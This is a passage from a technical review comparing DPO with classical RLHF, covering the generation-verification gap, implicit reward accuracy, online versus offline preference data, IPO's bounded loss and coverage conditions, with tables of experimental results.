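If the gap is responsible, removing it should remove the benefit of the second stage. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first made writing easier by asking for two-word summaries, with a limit of 5 tokens instead of 53. The policy then has little planning to learn, because almost nothing follows each token. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs. A round of training through the reward model improved the DPO policy's win rate by at most about one percentage point.

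They also made judging harder by using ROUGE-L as the true reward. ROUGE-L measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference. To compute this, a reward model would have to store the reference summary for every post, and a model that had stored those could write them out itself. In this setting, the extra round brought no improvement. A second pass of offline DPO did raise the score slightly, so the policy could still improve.

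Both results fit the argument, but they also have other possible explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full ones, so the original pairs leave fewer answers uncovered, and the gap should also be smaller if the KL penalty explains it. In the ROUGE-L test, a reward model that had failed to learn the reference summaries would guide any policy poorly, whether or not writing was harder than judging.

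If the argument is right, the advantage should also disappear when preference data are unlimited, because enough pairs would determine the policy directly. The experiments didn't approach that limit, and the lead stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points across the various fractions of the dataset used for training. The researchers expect a larger advantage on tasks that need long-range planning, such as extended conversations and work by AI agents, but they haven't tested this. All their experiments used one task, summarisation, and models of at most 6.9 billion parameters.

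### A dispute over implicit rewards

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) present the strongest challenge to part of this argument in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They agree that implicit rewards often rank answers less accurately than ordinary reward models, but deny that this is because answers are harder to write than to check. They trained both kinds of reward on graphs, using Pythia-1B. The chosen answer for each graph was a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point once and returns to the start, and the rejected answer was a route that failed to do this. Such a route is easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward picked the right answer in 99.3% of unseen cases, against 98.0% for the ordinary reward model, even though the policy used to compute it never produced a correct cycle.

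This is possible because the implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed relative to the reference model. With beta at 1, a correct route whose probability rises from one in a billion to 2.7 in a billion gains about one point of implicit reward, but the model will still almost never write it.

Razin and colleagues blame sensitivity to wording instead. An ordinary reward model scores the network's internal representation of the whole answer, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings. The implicit reward depends on the specific tokens, so training that raises it for one answer can lower it for a paraphrase. In a small test, the chosen answers agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. On paraphrases of those answers, ordinary reward models were right every time, while implicit rewards were right about 2% of the time, far below chance.

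The researchers then trained both kinds on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat, starting from six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the share of pairs that each kind ranked correctly.

| Test answers | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

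Implicit rewards did worse on new wording but better on new subjects, so ordinary reward models don't always generalise better. They did score higher in one test from *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark covering varied preferences. Two ordinary reward models averaged 62 and 70, while the implicit reward of a similarly sized model, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 trained with DPO, averaged 55. However, the two ordinary reward models were built on different language models, so the type of reward may not account for the whole difference.

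Razin and colleagues grant that a generation-verification gap may still explain why DPO's policies do worse than RLHF's. Their results weaken reward accuracy as evidence for the gap, but do not affect the win rates in the summarisation experiments. Their own explanation would also be a reason to prefer RLHF, since a policy trained with DPO may be harmed by the same dependence on wording.

### Practical uses of a separate reward model

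Developers also have practical reasons to keep a reward model, which don't depend on any theory of why it works. It can score answers to prompts that no person has labelled, as in InstructGPT's third stage, though the summarisation experiment showed that extra prompts don't always help. Razin and colleagues note that the same reward model can also filter training data, choose the best of several answers when the language model is in use, and label preference pairs for DPO itself.

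According to *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), several groups got much stronger results by repeating DPO on new answers than by using offline DPO. A developer who labels those answers with a reward model is combining the two methods, because DPO replaces PPO but the reward model from classical RLHF remains.

A developer can test a separate reward model before training any policy against it. *RewardBench* (2024) is a public test of this kind, and it includes the implicit rewards of models trained with DPO. But an implicit reward exists only after DPO has produced the policy, so a developer who finds a fault in it has already used the compute for that training run.

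Developers can also train separate reward models for aims that conflict. Meta trained one for helpfulness and another for safety because, as *Llama 2* (2023) explains, the two aims sometimes conflict and a single model may struggle to do well on both. Each model had its own mixture of training data, and the safety model's was 90% safety comparisons and 10% helpfulness comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a later system with the same division, in which the helpfulness model started from a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters and the safety model from one with 8 billion. With two scores, a developer can change how much each one counts without retraining either reward model. In ordinary DPO, the developer has to set the balance through how the preference pairs are chosen and labelled.

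### The reward model's own errors

A defender of DPO can reply that reinforcement learning optimises the wrong thing because it exploits the reward model's errors, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments on over-optimisation. A reward model's reliability can fall quickly on unfamiliar answers. In Razin and colleagues' tests, ordinary reward models lost about 9 points of accuracy when the answers were only paraphrased or translated, and 13 on maths and code.

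The summarisation experiments were a weak test of the problem of answers that the reward model overrates. Swamy and colleagues sampled all the answers for a round in one batch, before the policy changed. PPO keeps sampling from the updated policy, so it has many more chances to produce such answers.

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) compare RLHF with DPO when one of the networks is too limited for its task, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy can't represent the best policy, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If only the reward model is too limited, the advantage reverses, because RLHF passes the reward model's errors on to the policy while DPO learns directly from the preference pairs.

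Small experiments with GPT-2-large were consistent with this. RLHF beat an online version of DPO when Shi and colleagues gave RLHF the true reward and froze half of the policy's layers. DPO won when they trained only the last part of the reward model, whether or not they also restricted the policy. Even so, they expect RLHF to do better in most real cases, partly because they believe real preferences usually depend on a few factors, which a reward model can learn from less data.

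They also cite the 2023 sentiment experiment, in which DPO beat PPO, as a case where a weak reward model held RLHF back. That can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also beat the PPO runs that used the true reward.

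## The case that fresh answers matter more than the algorithm

On the third view, DPO trails classical RLHF mainly because developers first ran it on a fixed set of answers, often written by other models. If so, running DPO on fresh answers could close the gap without reinforcement learning, since its loss accepts any preference pair. Swamy and colleagues' summarisation experiment gives this view some support, because the better of its two main policies was also trained with DPO.

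### How DPO can use new answers

Online DPO creates its preference pairs during training. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a second language model to judge them.

1. The current policy writes two answers to a prompt.
2. The judge picks the better one. It compares the answers in both orders, and the two results are averaged, because such judges can favour an answer for its position.
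3. The optimiser updates the policy once, using the ordinary DPO loss on this pair.
4. The updated policy writes the answers to the next prompt.

In practice, each step uses a batch of 128 pairs. The policy's parameters now affect both which answers it generates and the loss on those answers. Guo and colleagues ignore the first effect by treating the two answers as fixed text, so the gradient is the same as in offline DPO.

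A reward model can also act as the judge, as it did for Swamy and colleagues.

Iterative DPO generates new answers only once per round, before a full DPO run on the new pairs. The reference model can stay the same throughout or be replaced by the latest policy at the start of each round. If it is replaced, the KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts within a round but not over the whole process.

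Semi-online DPO covers the range between offline and online training. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a study from Meta, describes this range by $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that writes the answers. Training is fully online when $s$ is 1 and offline when $s$ is infinite. With $s$ at 10 and 32 prompts in a batch, one copy of the model answers 320 prompts before a newer copy replaces it.

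### One loss, trained online and offline

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, separated the training answers from the algorithm by running a single loss both ways. These Google DeepMind researchers chose IPO (identity policy optimisation), a close relative of DPO. For each pair, IPO minimises

$$\Big(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

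DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log ratios grows, while IPO's is lowest at a specific gap (5 when beta is 0.1).

Tang and colleagues used a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters in place of human judgement. Given a prompt and two answers, it predicts which answer people would prefer. They used it to relabel four public datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness conversations, its harmlessness conversations, and comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. They trained the offline policy directly on the relabelled pairs. For online training, they fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs and used it to label the policy's new answers. The policy and the smaller preference model each had 770 million parameters.

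Both kinds of training eventually over-optimise, so comparing them at an arbitrary stopping point would be misleading. Tang and colleagues instead compared their quality at different levels of KL divergence from the SFT model. They measured quality as the win rate against a fixed, strong policy, with the golden model as judge. In every case, the win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew. Online training reached a higher peak on all four datasets and generally did better at the same divergence. Its lead at the peak was larger on the summaries and the helpfulness conversations than on the other two datasets.

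The set-up favoured offline training. Its labels came directly from the model later used to evaluate the results, while online training relied on an imitation of that model. The researchers also tried many settings for the offline runs but only one for the online runs. However, online training used more computing power, and the researchers didn't equalise this. They also drew their evaluation prompts from the training data, so the results don't cover new prompts.

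They did not run PPO because it needs answers from the current policy by design, and they saw no clear way to train it offline. The experiment therefore measures what IPO gains from fresh answers, but can't show whether PPO would use the same answers better.

### Five explanations for the gap

The advantage of online methods is as puzzling here as in Swamy and colleagues' work, because the preference model that labels the new answers was trained only on the offline pairs. Tang and colleagues tested five possible explanations.

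To test whether online training wins because the policy sees a wider range of answers, the researchers saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. They shuffled the pairs first, because the same starting model trained on the same pairs in the same order would have reproduced the online run. Although the new policy learned from the same answers as the online one, it did little better than ordinary offline training on three datasets and came close to the online policy only on Chatbot Arena. A wider range of answers alone therefore doesn't explain most of the gap. Light shuffling did no harm, which suggests that answers can be slightly out of date and still be useful.

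Tang and colleagues tested whether low-quality answers explained the weaker results of offline training. They had the finished online policy generate both answers in every pair and used the golden model to label them. Offline training on these much better answers barely improved on the SFT model, and the resulting policy was far worse than the one that had generated its training data. In theory, offline IPO should improve on the policy that generated the data, but the theory assumes that this policy could produce any possible answer. In practice, a well-trained policy produces only a narrow range.

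The third explanation concerns how accurately models tell better answers from worse ones. The separate preference model was more accurate than a policy of the same size used as a classifier through its implicit reward. It reached 70 to 90% accuracy in training, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%. Among the offline policies, though, accuracy had little to do with win rate. Online policies classified the original pairs slightly worse than chance, yet produced better answers than offline policies that classified 60 to 70% of them correctly. Making an offline policy a better classifier is therefore unlikely to improve its answers much. The test doesn't show how much online training benefits from its more accurate preference model, because only the policies varied.

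A contrastive loss, which raises the probability of one answer and lowers that of another, might also work poorly on offline data. To test this, the researchers replaced IPO with supervised training on the winner of each pair. Online training still did better than offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where they were about equal. But with this simpler loss, training on the shuffled online answers closely matched online training. Coverage may therefore explain much of the gap for supervised training on winners, even though it doesn't for IPO.

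Finally, fresh answers might be unnecessary for larger policies. With policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters, the gap between online and offline training narrowed slowly but didn't close. The gap between online training and training on a shuffled set of the answers it had generated closed faster on two of three tasks. Tang and colleagues couldn't tell whether still larger policies would eliminate the difference, and they didn't use state-of-the-art models.

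One change to the offline data did improve results. Pairs with at least one answer written by the SFT model worked better than pairs from two later stages of online training. Pairs with an SFT answer are close to on-policy when offline training starts, so they can support at least one solid improvement. Closeness to the current policy is therefore the best remaining explanation, but this result doesn't show why closeness helps.

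### When new answers help most

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, suggest that the benefit of fresh answers depends on how likely the best answers are under the reference model. They tested this with two artificial rewards based on length. One favoured the shortest answers, which the reference model rarely wrote, and the other favoured answers close to the dataset's average of 203 tokens, which the model wrote often.

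One experiment varied how many answers PPO sampled before moving to a newer policy. Sampling smaller batches more frequently sped up learning and produced shorter answers when short answers were best, but made almost no difference when answers of average length were best. Two other algorithms that learn from a policy's own answers showed the same pattern, although the most on-policy runs were sometimes unstable.

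The short-answer task suggests a plausible mechanism. A fixed dataset from the reference model contains few very short answers. Once training has made the policy a little more concise, some of its new answers are even shorter, and the reward model can score these higher. Training on them can then make the policy more concise again. But this relies on the reward model scoring answers accurately even when they differ from its training data, which is easier for brevity than for many other qualities people value.

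Tajwar and colleagues also built an online version of DPO, in which a reward model ranks the policy's new answers. On the short-answer task it learned faster than offline DPO and PPO and ended with a better policy, while on the average-length task all the methods performed similarly. They think that sampling new answers finds better ones, and that DPO's push away from rejected answers then quickly shifts probability towards them. They caution that online DPO may not always beat PPO.

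Real preferences are probably more like the short-answer task than the average-length one, except that human labellers usually favour answers much longer than those the reference model tends to write. The best answers are therefore uncommon here too. In a more realistic test, which used Pythia-1.4B and a reward model in place of human labellers, fresher answers also gave better results with both the reinforcement learning and the weighted-training methods tried.

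### Human ratings and the quality of the judge

Guo and colleagues provide the main human evidence for online DPO. They used the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 as the policy and the largest as the judge. Human raters compared the online DPO policy's answers with those of an offline DPO policy that had learned from human labels.

| Task | Online DPO preferred | Tie | Offline DPO preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
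| Reddit summaries | 64% | 29% | 8% |
| Helpfulness | 59% | 21% | 20% |
| Harmlessness | 60% | 36% | 4% |

IPO and SLiC, two other losses that don't use reinforcement learning, gained about as much from moving online, so the benefit isn't specific to DPO. On the summaries, an automatic judge's ratings of offline DPO fell sharply after about 3,500 steps, while its ratings of online DPO kept rising.

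The raters also compared four summaries at a time, one each from online DPO, offline DPO, classical RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which trains its reward model on a language model's labels. They chose online DPO's summary 58% of the time, offline DPO's 7%, RLHF's 6% and RLAIF's 3%, and the rest were ties. RLHF and RLAIF also learned from fresh answers, so freshness can't explain why online DPO beat them.

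Part of online DPO's advantage comes from the judge. When Guo and colleagues gave online DPO the same reward model as RLAIF, it still beat RLAIF, but it won less than 30% of comparisons against the version that used a language model as judge. The researchers suspect that the reward model became less reliable as the policy changed. Using smaller language models as judges also removed much of the advantage. The next table gives online DPO's win rate on the summaries, according to Gemini Pro.

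| Size of PaLM 2 judge | Against offline DPO | Against RLAIF | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 36% | 41% | 50% |
| Small | 47% | 52% | 64% |
| Large | 82% | 82% | 87% |

When the judge was no larger than the policy, online DPO lost to offline DPO, which was trained on human labels. Human raters saw less of a difference, giving online DPO an average score of 3.41 out of 5 and offline DPO 3.46. Online training sometimes helped even with a weak judge. On the helpfulness task, a policy one size larger than the extra-small judge beat offline DPO in 59% of comparisons. Still, the large win rates came from combining fresh answers with labels from a much stronger model, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

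A language model used as a judge has a practical advantage over a reward model, because a developer can change what it rewards by editing its instructions. When Guo and colleagues instructed the judge to prefer very short helpful answers, the policy's average answer length fell from about 120 tokens to 40. Answer quality also fell, but stayed slightly above that of the SFT model.

Online training may not need preference pairs either. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) have the judge score answers, then run supervised training in which the scores determine how much each answer counts. They use no reinforcement learning and report better results than both online AI feedback and online RLHF.

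### DPO against GRPO on maths and open-ended tasks

The 2025 Meta study is a cleaner test, comparing DPO at several refresh rates with GRPO, the online algorithm that omits PPO's value model. Every run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For maths, a program checked the final answers, and each DPO pair combined a correct attempt with an incorrect one. For open-ended requests from real ChatGPT conversations, a reward model scored the answers, and the best and worst formed the pair.

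In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, the offline runs learned from the starting model's own answers, scored the same way as in the online runs. The only difference was that the offline answers grew more outdated as training went on. The table shows accuracy on two maths tests and scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where a version of GPT-4 judges answers to open-ended requests.

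| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s$ = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, $s$ = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s$ = 5 | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s$ = 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

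Online DPO beat offline DPO by 5 points on Math500 and by 30 on AlpacaEval. The differences between online DPO and GRPO were much smaller. They were within the margin of error on maths, while online DPO led by 8 points on AlpacaEval and GRPO led by 4 on Arena-Hard. Refreshing the model that generates the answers only every 100 updates did not lower maths scores, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that slightly old answers do little harm.

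The presence of a reward model does not easily explain these results, because offline DPO had the same one. In the maths comparison, however, the researchers also updated the reference model in the semi-online and online DPO runs but kept it fixed in the offline run, which gave the semi-online and online runs more freedom to move away from the starting model. The open-ended runs all kept the reference model fixed, and the gap was larger in those runs.

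Neither pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one in DPO nor combining that version with GRPO's loss noticeably improved results on maths. The choice of training prompts and rewards mattered far more. Online DPO on open-ended requests alone reduced accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%, while training on both open-ended requests and maths problems raised it to 57.3%. All these results come from one 8-billion-parameter model that its developer had already post-trained, and none of the runs used PPO.

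### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng and colleagues proposed a rival account in 2025, the delta learning hypothesis, in which the gap in quality between the two answers in a pair matters more than where they came from. If so, a developer could pair answers from a better and a worse model, neither of which is the policy, and train offline.

One of Tajwar and colleagues' experiments fits this idea. They trained Mistral 7B with offline DPO on UltraFeedback, where a pair can contain one answer from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5. The model had written none of these answers, yet DPO improved it much more than supervised training on the chosen answers did. The researchers think the clear differences between the answers helped. But the model had previously learned from GPT-3.5's answers, so some of the data may have been close to what it would have written. The experiment also compared only offline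 methods, so it didn't measure what fresh answers would have added.

Tang and colleagues tested the effect of the quality gap between paired answers more directly. They paired answers from early in online training with clearly better ones from the end. Offline training on these pairs worked no better than training on pairs drawn entirely from the final policy, and worse than training on the original data. Results improved when the weaker answers came from the SFT model instead, but the wider gap still gave no consistent advantage over the original pairs, whose answers were also close to the SFT model's.

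In those experiments, a large gap between the two answers wasn't enough if both were far from anything the policy would write. The hypothesis may still hold for larger models or other kinds of data. The two accounts could also both be true, since the online methods choose pairs for contrast too. Meta's researchers, like Swamy and colleagues, paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones. But the offline run in the Meta study used the same rule, so the rule can't explain the online lead there.

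### Instability over repeated rounds

Training a policy on its own answers also exposes it to its own mistakes and its judge's. The Meta researchers often saw DPO training suddenly diverge, which they reduced by changing an optimiser setting. On open-ended requests, refreshing the model only every 100 updates was too unstable to use. On maths, online DPO with a fixed reference model could collapse into very short answers. The model's shorter solutions were more often correct at the start of training, and an unstable run pushed the model much too far towards short answers. Updating the reference model prevented the collapse in their main runs.

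Updating the reference model also risks carrying errors from one round into the next. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, studied this by training Llama 3.2 3B for three rounds, each with the previous policy as its reference model. A 13-billion-parameter reward model labelled the new answers, and the researchers then swapped the labels in a random share of pairs. GPT-4.1-nano compared the results with the SFT model's answers.

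| Labels swapped | Win rate after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

Without added errors, every round helped, so repetition itself wasn't the problem. With 10% of labels wrong, the third round undid part of the second round's gain. The decline was steeper on prompts from a different dataset, where the win rate went from 54.2% to 57.4% and then to 51.1%, leaving the policy worse than after one round. (At 70%, most labels point the wrong way, so a steady decline is what one would expect.)

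Fu and Xue propose using a weighted average of all earlier policies' parameters as the next reference model. With 10% of labels wrong, this raised the third-round win rate to 68.4%, compared with 63.7% for a simple average, which suggests that much of the benefit came from choosing the weights well. With half the labels wrong, averaging hardly helped. The study covers one small model and three rounds, and a real judge's errors are unlikely to be random. A judge that consistently overrates long or flattering answers would bias every round in the same direction, which could be worse than random mistakes that partly cancel out.

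## Whether DPO and RLHF solve the same problem

The proof that DPO and classical RLHF share an optimum assumes that the preference pairs cover every answer the policy could give, that people sometimes disagree about each pair, that the networks can represent the solution, and that the data are unlimited. Real training violates all of these conditions to some degree. The comparison depends on whether each violation harms DPO more than RLHF or harms both equally.

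RLHF's reward model and DPO's loss both assume the Bradley-Terry model, so preferences that violate it would harm both methods without favouring either. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that human preferences can be circular, with people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and that no set of rewards can reproduce this.

### Answers that no preference pair covers

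DPO's loss depends only on the answers in the dataset, so minimising it may produce a policy that RLHF would never choose. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers and a dataset of one pair, in which answer 1 is preferred to answer 2.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
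| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives answers 1 and 2 the probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

$$\log\big(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\big)$$

This expression does not include the probability of answer 3, the unlabelled answer. The loss is zero when $b$ is zero, so a policy with $b = 0$ that gives answer 3 90% of the time has the same loss as one that always gives the preferred answer. RLHF can't produce that policy, because its optimum multiplies each reference probability by some factor, and answer 3's reference probability is zero.

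Xu and colleagues prove more generally that any policy PPO could reach by perfectly optimising a fitted reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but the reverse is not true. Doing without a reward model therefore does not protect DPO from a reward model's mistakes. If PPO can exploit such a mistake, DPO's solutions include a policy with the same fault.

The claim that DPO has extra solutions depends on the zero in the table, a case the 2023 equivalence theorem excludes. Suppose the reference probabilities were 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 instead. A reward model trained on the single pair could then give answer 3 any score without changing its loss. With beta at 1, if that score were about 6.1 points above answer 1's, RLHF would also make answer 3 nine times as likely as answer 1. Without the zero, both methods allow the same bad policy, so any difference between them depends on which policy training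 finds.

DPO training that starts from the reference model wouldn't produce the bad policy in this example. Suppose each answer has its own adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. DPO raises the score of answer 1, lowers that of answer 2 by the same amount and doesn't change that of answer 3. If the starting probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the policy moves towards 1, 0 and 0, as PPO's does. If they are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, raising answer 1's score by 3 and lowering answer 2's by 3 reduces answer 3's probability from 1% to about 0.1%.

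In a real network, though, all answers share parameters, so training on one pair also changes the probability of others. Xu and colleagues tested this with small neural networks on eight prompts and eight possible answers, using pairs that covered only some of the answers. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some uncovered answers, but PPO's KL penalty kept the policy from moving towards them. The test was very small and the failure much milder than the one in the table, but it arose in ordinary training.

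Song, Swamy and colleagues put the coverage requirement in formal terms in *The Importance of Online Data* (2024). As Raheja and Pochhi state it, the condition compares a policy $\pi$ with the distribution $\mu$ that produced the training answers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right] \le C$$

A policy's coverage by the data can be measured by dividing the probability that it gives an answer by that answer's share of the data. This ratio is 100 for a policy that always gives an answer found in 1% of the data. Offline methods such as DPO can be guaranteed to find the best policy only if the ratio stays within some limit $C$ for every possible policy. PPO needs this limit only for the best policy.

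DPO's condition is practically impossible to meet for a real language model. With $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, at least one has a probability of $10^{-470}$ or less under $\mu$, and a policy that always gave that answer would make $C$ at least $10^{470}$. PPO's condition is far weaker, but it still requires the data to include answers like the best ones. Sampling new answers doesn't remove this requirement, because the reward model that scores them learned only from the original pairs. Both conditions concern the worst case. Networks often generalise from one answer to similar ones, so DPO can work well on data that fall far short of its condition.

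Song and colleagues also propose a hybrid method, HyPO, which adds a KL penalty on newly generated answers to the offline DPO loss. The policy has to generate text during training, but the method needs no labels for that text and no reward model. With reference probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, the KL divergence is 3.9 for the policy that favours answer 3 and 0.7 for the one that always gives answer 1, so the penalty would distinguish two policies that have the same DPO loss. However, Swamy and colleagues found in their review of the performance gap that penalties of this kind had closed only part of it.

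### Preferences that are nearly certain

Under Bradley-Terry, an 80% preference corresponds to a reward difference of 1.39, a 99% preference to 4.6, and a 100% preference to an infinite difference. Azar, Guo and colleagues (2023) saw a problem with this mapping in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. According to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), they argued that when preferences are certain or nearly certain, DPO overfits the pairs and in effect ignores the KL penalty.

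Under the optimal policy, the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one are the reference model's odds multiplied by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the reward difference. If the reference model gives the two answers equal odds and $\Delta r$ is 1.39, the optimal policy gives the chosen answer 80% of the time at a beta of 1 and 57% at a beta of 5, so a larger beta keeps the policy closer to the reference model. If $\Delta r$ is infinite, the policy gives the chosen answer every time, whatever the value of beta.

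This can happen even when people disagree. If a dataset has one label per pair, every pair looks unanimous, even one on which people would split 60 to 40. The DPO loss on such a pair is 0.22 when the chosen answer leads by 1.39 in implicit reward and 0.007 when it leads by 5. It keeps falling as the lead grows, so training always favors a larger lead, though less and less strongly. If the pair had ten labels, eight for one answer and two for the other, the average loss would be lowest at a lead of 1.39.

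Training a reward model on the same labels also favours wider gaps between its scores, and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) describes IPO, which Azar and colleagues proposed, as a response to overfitting in both DPO and RLHF. But RLHF fits the reward and optimises the policy in separate stages. A developer can stop training the reward model while its scores are still moderate, and beta then works as intended in the second stage. In DPO, widening the reward difference means moving the policy away from the reference model.

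### How IPO limits the reward difference

Azar and colleagues start from a more general objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $y'$ is a competing answer from the distribution $\mu$, and $\Psi$ is any function that never decreases as the preference probability $q$ rises. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that RLHF and DPO correspond to the inverse of the logistic function, $\Psi(q) = \log(q/(1-q))$. Under Bradley-Terry, this function turns the preference probability back into a reward difference, which goes to infinity as $q$ approaches 1. IPO uses $\Psi(q) = q$, so an answer's reward is $w(y)$, its average chance of beating an answer from $\mu$, which can't exceed 1.

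The optimal policy has the same form as before, with $w$ in place of the reward. For any two answers it satisfies

$$h(y_1, y_2) = \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)} - \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} = \frac{w(y_1) - w(y_2)}{\beta}$$

A developer could train a policy by minimizing the squared difference between the two sides, but doesn't know the win rates. The dataset contains only a label $I$ for each pair, which is 1 if $y_1$ won and 0 if it lost. If both answers are drawn independently from $\mu$, $I$ can replace $w(y_1) - w(y_2)$ without changing the best policy. This is because $h$ times the label has the same average over all pairs as $h$ times the difference in win rates. The two averages are equal because $h$ is a term for $y_1$ minus the corresponding term for $y_2$, and the average win rate over $\mu$ is one half.

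Each pair also counts in both orders. With the chosen answer first, the label is 1 and the error is $(h - 1/\beta)^2$. With the rejected answer first, the label is 0 and $h$ changes sign, so the error is $h^2$. Adding the two gives

$$\Big(h - \frac{1}{\beta}\Big)^2 + h^2 = 2\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \text{constant}$$

This is the IPO loss, with its fixed target of $1/(2\beta)$, that Tang and colleagues used to compare online and offline training. The table shows how far each loss would move the log ratio between two answers at $\beta = 0.1$ if the dataset consisted only of many labels for that pair.

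| Share of people who prefer the chosen answer | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 4.1 | 1 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | No limit | 5 |

A shift of 5 multiplies the odds by about 148, so IPO limits changes but still allows large ones. The 2024 survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* describes a small artificial experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not. This advantage doesn't always carry over to chat models. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with DPO won 25.1% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons after a correction for answer length, while the same model trained with IPO won 20.4%.

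IPO also optimises something different from RLHF. Its rewards are win rates against $\mu$, so changing which answers are in the dataset can change the best policy, even if people's preferences stay the same and the data are unlimited. IPO doesn't solve the coverage problem either. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* notes that IPO, like DPO, controls the ratio between the two answers in a pair but not how close each probability stays to the reference model's. In the example with three answers, answer 3 is also missing from the IPO loss.

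### Networks that can't represent the solution

The policy and the reward model can differ in what they can represent. InstructGPT, for example, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy. The comparison by Shi and colleagues assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation. It also covers cases where both networks are too limited and cases where neither is.

| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy can represent the best policy | Better method |
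|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Neither; both find the best policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF, or a tie |
| No | Yes | DPO, or a tie |
| No | No | A tie if both can represent the same rewards; otherwise either can win |

One of their examples shows how an advantage can arise. Three answers have true rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy is restricted so that the log probability of answer 3 always lies halfway between those of answers 1 and 2. DPO tries to raise the probabilities of answers 1 and 2 relative to answer 3, but under this restriction raising one lowers the other. The two effects cancel out, so DPO stays with the reference model.

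RLHF optimises the average reward, so it can make one of the good answers unlikely. It moves nearly all the probability to either answer 1 or answer 2, which makes answer 3 rare. With beta at 0.1, the resulting policy scores about 0.89 after the KL penalty, while the reference model scores 0.67.

Moving the same restriction to the reward model reverses the result. The reward model must now score answer 3 halfway between the others, so its best fit scores all three equally, and RLHF keeps the policy at the reference model. DPO's policy is now unrestricted, so it can split its probability between the two good answers, and it scores about 0.96.

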